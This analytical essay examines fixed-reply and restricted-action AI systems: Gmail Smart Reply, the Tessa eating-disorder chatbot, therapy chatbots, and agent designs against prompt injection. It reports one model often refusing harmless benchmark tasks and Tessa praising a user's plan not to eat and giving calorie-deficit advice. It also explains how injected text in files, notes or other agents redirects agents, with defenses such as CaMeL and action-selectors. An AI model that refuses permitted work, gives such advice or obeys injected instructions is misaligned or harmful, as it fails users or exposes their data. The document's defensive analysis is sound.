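The check works because the user knows what she wants to say and whom she is writing to. A claimant texts the helpline because she doesn't know the rule, so she can't tell when a reply is wrong for her case. The same is true of someone who asks a health chatbot for advice. To get a comparable check, the helpline would have to let a caseworker choose among its suggestions.

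The user's veto also affected how Google tuned the system. Kannan and colleagues write that showing suggestions slightly too often may help, because an unused suggestion does very little harm, but that would be bad advice for a system that sends replies without the user's approval.

However, the user mainly protects her own interests. She may send a quick yes that the recipient finds cold, or agree to weekend work because a suggested reply made it easy. Google judged success mainly by how often people used the suggestions, and Robertson and colleagues object that such counts leave out the social context. In safe bandit terms, Google measured reward but did not separately measure harm to the recipient.

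### A faster selector for the same set

In 2017, Google replaced the LSTM but kept the fixed set of replies. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes the new selector. One network turns the email into a vector $h_x$, and another turns each reply into a vector $h_y$. The score is their dot product, $h_x\cdot h_y$, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Because the set is fixed, Google can compute all the reply vectors in advance. When an email arrives, the system computes only the email's vector and looks for the replies that score highest with it.

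An early version got 67% as many clicks per suggestion shown as the LSTM. It favoured long replies closely tied to the email, such as "It's printed" in answer to "Did you manage to print the document?" Henderson and colleagues added a bonus for common replies, which brought back "Yes, I did" and raised the figure to 88%. The LSTM, by contrast, had needed a penalty for common replies. With better training data and extra inputs, such as the subject line, the final version reached 104% of the LSTM's click rate, with 1% of its delay.

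Google could make this change without reapproving any replies, because the guarantee depends on the approved set and not on the selector. The change also did not affect coverage loss. Henderson and colleagues state that their method doesn't address generating new replies.

### Generated replies in Gmail

Google began offering generated replies in September 2024, when it gave some paying customers suggestions written by Gemini, its large language model. Google explained in *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) that users sometimes want to say more than "Sounds good to me!" In May 2025, Google's chief executive, Pichai, announced a version that would also search the user's past emails and stored files (*Google I/O 2025*). If someone asked the user for advice about a road trip, it could suggest a reply in the user's usual style, with details from an old itinerary.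 He said this would make replies more relevant and more like the user's own writing.

Google made the change more broadly in January 2026, when it introduced Suggested Replies, which draft a response from the conversation in the user's tone. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes them as "an update to Smart Replies", and Fortune (2026) also reported them as the old feature under a new name. So for users with the new version, generated text has replaced the fixed set as the main kind of suggestion.

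The replacement was still incomplete in May 2026. Suggested Replies worked only in English, and people with free accounts could get them only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. Stony Brook University's *Turning On/Off AI Features (Nudges, Smart Reply, Smart Compose) in Google Mail*, last updated in November 2025, still described Smart Reply as a separate setting for simple answers such as "Thanks". Google did not mention retiring the fixed set in its announcements, so some users may still get replies from it.

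All the reasons Google gave concern helpfulness: more detail, a closer match to the user's style and less time spent on email. In effect, Google was trying to reduce coverage loss. The Enron audit suggests that generated replies can do this. When Shay and colleagues gave the same emails to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, the first sentences of its replies averaged 9.54 words, close to the human average. The replies were also closer in meaning to what the employees wrote. Their average cosine similarity was 0.309, compared with 0.252 for the best of the three Smart Reply suggestions, though both figures are low. Shay and colleagues caution that there are "no bounds" on the text GPT-3 generates.

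Generated replies can also contain factual errors, such as a wrong flight time, that a fixed reply like "Sounds good to me!" can't. Google warns on its help pages that Gemini features "may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information". Users can see which emails a personalised suggestion drew on, edit the draft and decide whether to send it. Checking a draft is more important than checking a fixed reply, and harder, because the user has to verify facts in a longer text.

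Google has continued to expand free-text drafting. In November 2026, it extended Help me write, which drafts whole emails from a short instruction, to all adult users of its Workspace office software and turned it on by default (Google, 2026). Company data reported by Fortune indicate that 70% of business users who tried the tool took Gemini's suggestion, but the data don't show how many drafts contained errors.

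Software can also take over the sending. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) found signs in unreleased Gmail code that Gemini would carry out inbox tasks but wait for the user's confirmation before sending any email. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude can already write and send Gmail messages without asking permission. A user who allows this loses both of Smart Reply's protections, because no list limits what the email can contain and she doesn't read it before it goes out.

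## The Tessa chatbot: from prewritten answers to generated ones

Smart Reply sends a suggestion only when the user taps Send, but Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, sent its replies straight to people who worried about their weight. Researchers had written the replies in advance, and the programme helped slightly in a randomised trial. The company that ran the software later added AI-generated answers, and in May 2023 users reported that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice.

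### The scripted programme and its trial

Tessa delivered a version of Student Bodies, an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The Hospitalist (2022) reported that the original course needed trained moderators, who spent over 45 minutes with participants. A chatbot would be much cheaper. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, helped pay for the research, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

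According to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022), Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on topics such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of thinness. Tessa asked a question, the user answered in her own words, and Tessa sent a prewritten response and moved on. X2AI's software could also classify an answer as positive, negative or unsure, so the script could respond differently to each. Tessa therefore chose among approved responses partly by using AI, and Chan and colleagues call it a hybrid.

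The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.20 standard deviations more in the Tessa group than in the waiting-list group after three months, and by 0.19 more after six months. A difference of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen Tessa user has about a 56% chance of having improved more than a randomly chosen woman on the waiting list.

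Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more with Tessa at three months, by 0.29 standard deviations, but not at six. Tessa made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted the thin ideal. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the Tessa group at three months (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six.

The trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's research advisory council, told The Hospitalist that this made it hard to know how Tessa compared with other kinds of help. The trial also followed women who did not yet have an eating disorder, whereas NEDA planned to offer Tessa on its website to people who screened positive for one as well. The same approved replies would then reach people whose situations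 the trial had left out.

### Praise for the wrong answer

Chan and colleagues reviewed Tessa's transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. In all, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 messages. Seven reviewers divided up the transcripts and brought any reply that looked wrong to the rest of the team. The most common problem was that Tessa couldn't respond properly to answers its writers hadn't anticipated.

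Some of the worst failures involved praise. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa replied "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". Another user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. A third wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa urged her to keep recognising her great qualities. A reviewer who read any of these replies without the user's message would have had no reason to object. The first, for example, would have been appropriate for someone whose goal was to eat breakfast every day.

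Chan and colleagues don't give an error rate, so it is hard to say how often this happened. They set no criteria for a wrong reply and did not measure whether the reviewers agreed. After 10 March 2020, having made many changes, they went through 26,305 lines of user comments and reported only several minor errors. But that count depends on what the reviewers were willing to accept. In the revised script, Tessa responds to "Don't eat" with "Thanks for taking the time to think about this". The new reply no longer praises the plan but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't address the plan either. A human moderator would have asked the user what she meant.

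They replaced much of the other praise in the same way, with neutral statements that fit more situations but were less helpful in each. They also used the classifier more, so that a user who wrote "I hate myself" would get a gentler reply. But the classifier also made mistakes, and Tessa responded "Great!" when one user answered "No, sorry" to a challenge to post an unretouched photo.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that such mismatched replies are evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based. That seems wrong for the reply about great qualities, because a script that sends the same text after every answer will produce this error without any AI. Chan and colleagues also list the AI classifier among the remedies.

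Tessa also had a crisis module, which looked for phrases such as "hurting myself". "Don't eat" contained none of these phrases. The module activated nine times during the study. In one case, a user wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about her body. Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life, then kept repeating itself until she gave up and never came back.

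### Why approving each reply is not enough

In these examples, the harm of a reply depends on the situation of the person who receives it. Let $c(x,a)$ be the expected harm of reply $a$ in situation $x$. A reviewer who approves a reply usually has some situation $x_a$ in mind and establishes that $c(x_a,a)$ is within the limit $\tau$. This does not bound the reply's harm in any other situation.

Suppose a chatbot has 200 prewritten replies and its users' messages fall into 50 kinds of situation, which makes $200\times 50=10{,}000$ pairs of reply and situation. If reviewers consider each reply only in the situation its author had in mind, they check 200 pairs, or 2% of the total. If 1 in 100 of the other 9,800 pairs is harmful, the reviewers miss 98 harmful pairs even if they judge every pair they check correctly.

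| What the reviewers check | Pairs | Time at two minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply in its intended situation | 200 | 7 hours |
| Each reply in three situations where the script allows it | 600 | 20 hours |
| Every reply in every situation | 10,000 | 333 hours |
| Every reply after every sequence of two situations | 500,000 | 16,667 hours |

Checking all 10,000 pairs would take one person about two months, which a charity might manage. But the right reply often depends on what the user said earlier, and accounting for one earlier message raises the work to about eight years. Chan and colleagues likewise write that the possibilities and the errors grow exponentially as conversations get longer.

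If each reply is allowed in only three situations, checking takes only 20 hours, but the selector then has to recognise the situation. Suppose it misreads 5% of 10,000 messages, so that 500 users get a reply that nobody checked for their situation. If its mistakes were random, about five of those replies would be harmful. But selectors tend to confuse messages that sound alike, such as "I felt best when I was fit" and "I felt best when I was underweight". If a fifth of the mistakes lead to a harmful reply, 100 users get one.

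Designers can avoid relying on the selector by using only replies that are acceptable in all 50 situations, meaning $\max_x c(x,a)\le\tau$. Tessa's revised thank-you comes close to this, but it is less helpful as a result. Designers can also replace typed answers with buttons. With four buttons under each question, reviewers can check every combination of button and reply. However, a user who plans to stop eating may press "eat more vegetables", and the chatbot then never receives the typed answer that would have revealed the danger.

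### The upgrade and the diet advice

The researchers hoped to launch Tessa on NEDA's website in February 2022. That October, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over unhealthy ones such as chips. The wording soon disappeared, but WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports a dispute over its origin. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, says it was prewritten. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research, says her team did not write it. They could both be right if someone else had added text to the script.

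Cass also upgraded its systems in 2022 and gave Tessa what Rauws calls an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model to write new answers. He says NEDA reported in early 2023 that an answer from this feature fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

In May 2023, news broke that NEDA was closing its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had contacted the year before, and directing visitors to resources that included Tessa. Traffic to the chatbot rose by 600%, according to Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023). One of the new users was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it mentioned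 healthy eating habits. When she asked for details, it told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

Maxwell posted about this online. She told reporters that NEDA at first called her claims a lie, then deleted its post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar answers when she tried Tessa (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa offline.

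A doctor might give the same advice to a patient who needed to lose weight, and Maxwell said that it might sound benign to most people. So the generated answers failed in the same way as the praise for "Don't eat", because the text was unremarkable but wrong for the person reading it. But if these answers had been prewritten, an expert could have read the calorie figures and removed them before any user saw them. She wouldn't have needed to work through 50 situations, because diet tips are risky for most people who visit an eating-disorder charity's website.

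NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to the change. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Rauws said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. These accounts could both be true if the contract let Cass improve its software without announcing each change. Both organisations apologised.

This is a single incident, and none of these reports gives the number of users harmed. Maxwell and Conason were testing Tessa, and it isn't clear how many people who came to it for help got similar advice. Thompson told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen anything like this before. Even if none of those users had received such advice, we could only conclude that its rate was below about 1 in 1,760, and Rauws's account of the earlier answer suggests that at least one did. Thompson also didn't say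 how many of the 5,289 had received generated answers. We therefore can't tell from this case whether Tessa did more harm after the upgrade than before it, when it was already praising people for not eating.

Cass also reported unusual activity that suggested an attack by bots or malicious users. An attack might explain some strange replies, but Maxwell's first question was one any visitor might have asked.

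### Changes to an approved system

A list of approved responses limits what a chatbot can send only while the software still uses it. After the diet advice came to light, Thompson described Tessa to Yahoo Life as a "closed system" with set responses, which would ask the user to rephrase if it didn't understand her. That was a fair description of the version the researchers had tested. But NEDA would have had trouble telling that version from one that generated some of its answers without looking at the software, since a chatbot can follow its script for most of a conversation and generate text only when a user asks an unexpected question.

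NEDA could have detected the change simply by keeping its own copy of the approved replies and comparing every outgoing message with it. The first generated answer would not have matched, and the system could have sent a default reply instead. The check would have to run on a computer that NEDA controlled, because otherwise an upgrade could remove it along with the menu. The comparison would also have shown immediately whether the advice about snacks was in the script that the researchers handed over.

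Comparing text would not catch an update that makes the selector send approved replies to the wrong people. To detect this problem, NEDA could keep a set of test messages, including "Don't eat", and run them through the chatbot after every update. Tessa's history suggests that even minor updates need this testing. In January 2020, the research team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number, and afterwards some people could not unsubscribe. One of them wrote "STOP" and "GO AWAY" and confirmed that she wanted no more messages, but she still received another.

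Chan and colleagues recommend reading transcripts regularly even after a chatbot is finished. Their own review took at most 60 hours over six months, or about a minute and a half per user. At an advisory meeting on generative AI for mental health held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, one speaker also called for managing risks throughout a product's life and for robust monitoring after its release.

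### Do scripted therapy chatbots help less?

The most direct evidence comes from Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a scripted version or one with generated text for two weeks. Each version asked users to describe a problem and then gave its interpretation. Users confirmed that the interpretation was right 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% with the scripted one. This gap is too large to be chance, even allowing for the many users who described several problems.

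The 29 points are a rare measurement of how much helpfulness is lost with prewritten text, though they combine coverage loss and selection loss. The script probably had no category for some users' problems, and in other cases the software picked the wrong one. Yet users were about equally satisfied with the two versions, with average scores of 24.0 for the scripted one and 23.5 for the other, and felt equally strong bonds with them. Perhaps a wrong guess matters little if the user can correct it and carry on. The trial was too small and too short to settle this, and every author worked for Woebot Health.

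The generative version was also tightly constrained. It kept the structure of the scripted exercises. One classifier kept messages with signs of a crisis away from the language model, another caught off-topic messages, and further checks screened the model's output. Researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. But a reply could pass this review and still be wrong for the user. When a user wrote only that they were "hungover", the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". For a user with a drinking problem, that reply would be much like Tessa's misplaced praise.

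Therabot, a chatbot that generates its replies, had more encouraging clinical results. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four and eight weeks, symptoms in all three groups had fallen more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list.

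This result can't be fairly compared with Tessa's smaller effects. Most of Therabot's participants had a diagnosed illness, so they had more room to improve, and they got daily prompts to use it for four weeks. A person also monitored every interaction, according to an article quoted in Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 100 active users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made about one correction per 2,000 messages. Nobody monitored Tessa in real time. At Therabot's rate, an unsupervised service with 70,000 equally active users a year would leave about 9,100 inappropriate replies uncorrected, though newer models may do better.

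Reviews that pool many trials find no clear difference between the two kinds of chatbot. The table shows the improvement over control groups, in standard deviations, reported in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

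| Review and symptom | Scripted | Language model or other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Du, Ren and colleagues, depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Du, Ren and colleagues, anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Gong and colleagues, depression | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Gong and colleagues, anxiety | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |

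This doesn't establish that scripted chatbots work just as well. The first interval for language models rests on three studies and runs from considerable harm to a very large benefit. Gong and colleagues had more trials (29), but their second category covers all AI chatbots, not only those built on language models, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. A smaller review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten studies for depression and eight for anxiety. It also found that AI chatbots reduced depression, by 0.40 standard deviations, but they had almost no effect on anxiety. In all these reviews, the two kinds of chatbot were mostly tested with different users and against different control groups, so even a clear difference in results would be hard to attribute to how they produce text.

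The trials are also a poor guide to harm, because they tend to leave out the people a wrong reply would endanger most. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone with a suicide attempt in the past year or a current plan, and Du, Ren and colleagues excluded studies of people at risk of suicide. A public website can't screen its visitors so carefully. Some researchers are now designing scripts for people who are already ill. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a scripted chatbot that delivers a single session to people waiting for eating-disorder treatment.

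### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health launched its chatbot in 2017 and retired the app on 30 June 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar that the app shut down because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* adds a commercial reason: a broad preference for more adaptive, generative systems.

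None of these reasons implies that the scripts had stopped helping people. They suggest that a company that writes its replies in advance and seeks approval for them must spend heavily before it can sell anything, while a general-purpose chatbot can reach many of the same users without being marketed as treatment. People who relied on a scripted app may be left with a chatbot that no clinician has reviewed. In one set of tests described in the same paper, widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, and did worst when the user had delusions.

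## Agents restricted to a fixed list of actions

Tessa and Woebot could only send text, but a language-model agent can also call tools, which are functions in other software that search a database, send an email or move a file. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software runs the call. The result is added to the model's input and helps determine the next call. For example, an agent dealing with a missing payment might look up the claimant's case, read the latest letter in it and email her a form.

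This loop creates a security problem. The model receives the user's request and the letter as one stream of text, and it may treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction. Planting text to redirect a model in this way is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a file.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They propose six designs that give up some generality for protection. The strictest in effect limits the agent to a list of approved actions.

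### The action-selector pattern

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees their results. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot with three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, sending her to the settings page to change her password, and sending her there to change her payment details.

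On the benefits helpline, the pattern would work like this:

1. A claimant writes, "Did you get my report?"
2. The model receives her message and the list of actions, and picks "show case status". Software rejects any output that isn't on the list.
3. The software runs the action and retrieves her case record, which includes notes written by other people.
4. The software shows her the record. The model never receives it.

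Suppose one of the notes contains an injected instruction to email the file to a stranger. An ordinary agent would read the note before choosing its next action. If $u$ is the user's request, $d_i$ is the data returned by the $i$-th action and $f$ is the model's way of choosing, an ordinary agent's next action is

$$a_{t+1}=f(u,d_1,\dots,d_t).$$

The action-selector chooses $a=f(u)$, and the note can't change this choice because it isn't an input to $f$. This holds however easily the model is fooled, and without a classifier or a measure of distance between texts. If a request needs several actions, the model has to choose them all before any runs.

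The pattern limits who can influence the choice, but harm is still possible. The model may misunderstand the claimant and close her case. The note also still appears on her screen and could contain a misleading link.

The argument assumes that $u$ comes only from the user. If she pastes in text from a malicious website, that text can affect which action the model chooses, but only from the list. The software must also keep earlier results out of the conversation history, or they will be part of the input for her next question.

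Requests from another agent are a further risk. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a system of three agents, each protected against injection. One agent copied database text into its instructions to another. The second agent treated the text as trusted and carried out an action that the user had not requested. Their remedy is to pass such data through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read.

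### A file assistant and a furniture shop

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to ten cases. One is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer, for instance by moving all tax-related PDFs into one folder. An attacker may control the names or contents of some files.

An assistant that can run any command could do the job, but it might delete files by mistake even if nobody attacked it. Asking the user to approve each command would be tedious, and most users couldn't tell what the commands did. The action-selector pattern makes the assistant immune to injected text in the files because the model never sees their contents, but for the same reason the model can't tell which files concern tax. A predefined command could look for "tax" in the filename, but it would miss a scanned receipt called IMG_2041.pdf. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the pattern moves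 most of the work into designing the commands and mostly loses the benefit of the model's flexible search.

In another case, a furniture retailer's chatbot answers questions and handles returns and cancellations. The main risk comes from the user's message. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting a harmful prompt, or a user might coax the chatbot into saying something embarrassing and post a screenshot. A classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture would help, but someone could put a relevant question and an irrelevant one in the same message.

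The stricter design uses a list of requests that a genuine customer might make. The software compares each message with the list, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and runs the closest listed request if it is similar enough. The stated drawback is that the chatbot will block a harmless request if the developers didn't think of it and it resembles nothing on the list, which is coverage loss in the terms used for the helpline.

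Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that an attacker can manipulate embeddings, but reason that every request on the list is presumably safe to run. Looking up opening hours is safe, but cancelling an order is safe only if the customer wants to cancel it, and embeddings often place "cancel my order" close to "don't cancel my order". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend authentication, so that the chatbot can act only on orders placed by the person using it. This protects other customers but doesn't prevent a mistaken cancellation.

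### Matching requests to the list

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) provide some evidence on how often software matches a request to the right item. Their system, SafeShield, checks and routes messages for small language models. They tested its routing on 2,002 banking queries, each belonging to one of 77 categories called intents. For each query, SafeShield retrieved similar examples from a store with five per intent, and a four-billion-parameter model then chose the intent.

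SafeShield classified 82.72% of queries correctly. The same model without retrieved examples reached 27.77%, and a competing framework with the same model and number of examples reached 82.89%. The examples therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. SafeShield still misclassified about 346 queries. Some of these errors may have been minor because many of the intents overlap, and a larger model would probably make fewer.

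A wrong match would do more harm in an action-selector, because the system would then run the wrong action. In SafeShield, a model receives handling instructions for the matched intent and then writes free text, so its reply might still be useful after a wrong match. Designers of action-selectors can reduce the damage by having the system ask the user to confirm any irreversible action, with a question such as "Do you want to cancel order 1182?"

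The test also didn't include any requests from outside the list. If 10% of real requests matched none of the 77 intents and the selector always chose one anyway, its accuracy would fall to about 74%. Requiring a closer match before acting would prevent some of these errors, but it would also block more requests that the list does cover.

### Slots

Actions, like replies, can be templates with slots. Suppose the helpline adds the action "send [document] to [recipient]". If the slots accept only documents and addresses already on file for the case, the agency can check the rule that fills them. But if the model can write any address, the action can send a claimant's documents to anyone.

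It also matters where the value comes from. If the model fills the slots using only the user's request, injected text in the returned data still has no influence. But many useful tasks need values from the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The assistant fixes the two steps and the recipient before it opens the calendar, so injected text in a calendar entry can't add a step or redirect the email. The injected text can still change the body of the email, because the body comes from the calendar.

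Sometimes the user lets the data decide what the agent should do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested their own agent on simulated banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked, using a permitted action. To refuse only the fraudulent payment, it would have had to judge that the request looked suspicious. Rules about where data came from could have prevented the payment only by blocking every payment based on the file, including genuine ones.

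Narrower slots, such as those that accept only a yes or no, a number or a category from a fixed list, leave less room for this. For a medical chatbot, another of their cases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest recording a patient's symptoms in a structured form with no open-ended text. Progent, a tool for restricting agents, uses limits that someone has to write for each agent. According to *Agent-Sentry* (2026), these limits cover both the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them.

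Letting an agent choose a number can still cause harm if the number is an amount of money. A bank could cap each payment at $500 and allow payments only to people the customer has paid before. That limits the loss from one call, but ten calls could move $5,000.

### Permitted actions in a harmful order

For the file assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the commands to find and move files each seem harmless, but an agent with both could find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, make the same objection to lists of allowed commands, because an agent might read a secret in one permitted step and leak it in a later one.

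The helpline could have this problem too. "Change the email address on a case" and "email the case file to the address on the case" are both routine requests. If a stranger makes the first request and then the second, the helpline sends him someone else's file.

As with Tessa's replies, an action approved in one situation may not be safe in another, but an agent's own earlier actions can also create the new situation. Standard bandit models leave this out because they assume that a choice in one round doesn't affect the consequences of later choices. A per-round limit from those models therefore can't be applied to an agent without further work.

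Checking every sequence by hand is impractical, as it was for Tessa's conversations. Even 20 actions without slots form 8,000 sequences of three. The same difficulty arises when someone combines permitted text replies.

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses the whole sequence of actions from the user's request, so injected data can't lead it to a harmful sequence. The pattern doesn't protect against a dishonest user or a model that misreads the request.

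An alternative is to write rules that apply to every sequence. Odersky and colleagues have the agent write its actions as a program in the Scala language and put confidential documents in a special container. The program may compute with the contents, for example to compare two contracts. But the compiler rejects the program before it runs if a step that handles the contents could also write to an ordinary file or contact the internet. This rules out a class of leaks without anyone having to list the sequences.

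But such a rule has to describe the actual harm. A rule that case files may go only to the claimant's registered address would not prevent the helpline's leak, because the stranger has just changed that address. The agency would need another safeguard, such as confirming the change through the old address first.

### Looser designs

Four of the other designs let the agent make more use of outside data while restricting what that data can influence.

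| Design | How it works | What outside text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks listed actions and never reads the results | What the user sees, but not the choice of action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any data | The values passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The treatment of that document |
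| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while another reads the data but has no tools | Values that the planning model handles without seeing them |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the system reads any data | Values, and which of the program's branches runs |

The sixth design, context minimisation, deals with injected text in the user's own message. The system uses the message to choose an action, then deletes the message before the model writes a reply.

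Map-reduce solves much of the file assistant's problem. A separate model reads each file and answers whether it concerns tax, and ordinary software moves the files marked yes. A malicious file could cause its own move to the wrong folder, but it couldn't affect any other file. The method works less well for tasks that depend on comparing documents, because no single model reads more than one.

How much code-then-execute protects depends on the program the model writes. Garby and colleagues found two runs in which the model, told to follow a file's instructions precisely, wrote a program with a branch for each tool. Although the program was fixed in advance, the file's contents could still trigger any of the tools.

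### How many tasks restricted agents complete

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue from case studies and don't measure how many tasks an action-selector would complete. The closest measurements are of CaMeL, a code-then-execute system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Most come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, Slack messaging and travel, with injected instructions meant to divert the agent.

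CaMeL is much more flexible than an action-selector. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file. CaMeL can write a program that reads the file, has a model without tools extract the amount, and passes that amount to the payment tool. An action-selector could pay the bill only if a developer had already written a command for paying bills from files.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, and on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

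| Model | AgentDojo version, unrestricted | With CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, unrestricted | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

CaMeL lowered the success rates of the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by 5 to 21 percentage points. It roughly halved the success rates of the other three models on the AgentDojo version. Fable 5's scores on that version are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL lowered its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. The 95% intervals extend about 5 to 11 points either side of each figure.

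Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. An unrestricted agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong data.

CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks on the AgentDojo version from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lowered its task completion by 13 points without measurably improving its security on this test. But the test used standard attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded at least sometimes against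 every leading model.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested restrictions against much stronger attacks. It introduced ELBA, a system in which agents write programs that a compiler checks against a security policy. The test simulated the worst case by forcing any part of the agent that read an injected instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. But the agent again completed far fewer tasks under the restrictions. With Claude Opus 4.7, it completed 351 of 735 attacked tasks with policies, compared with 523 without them.

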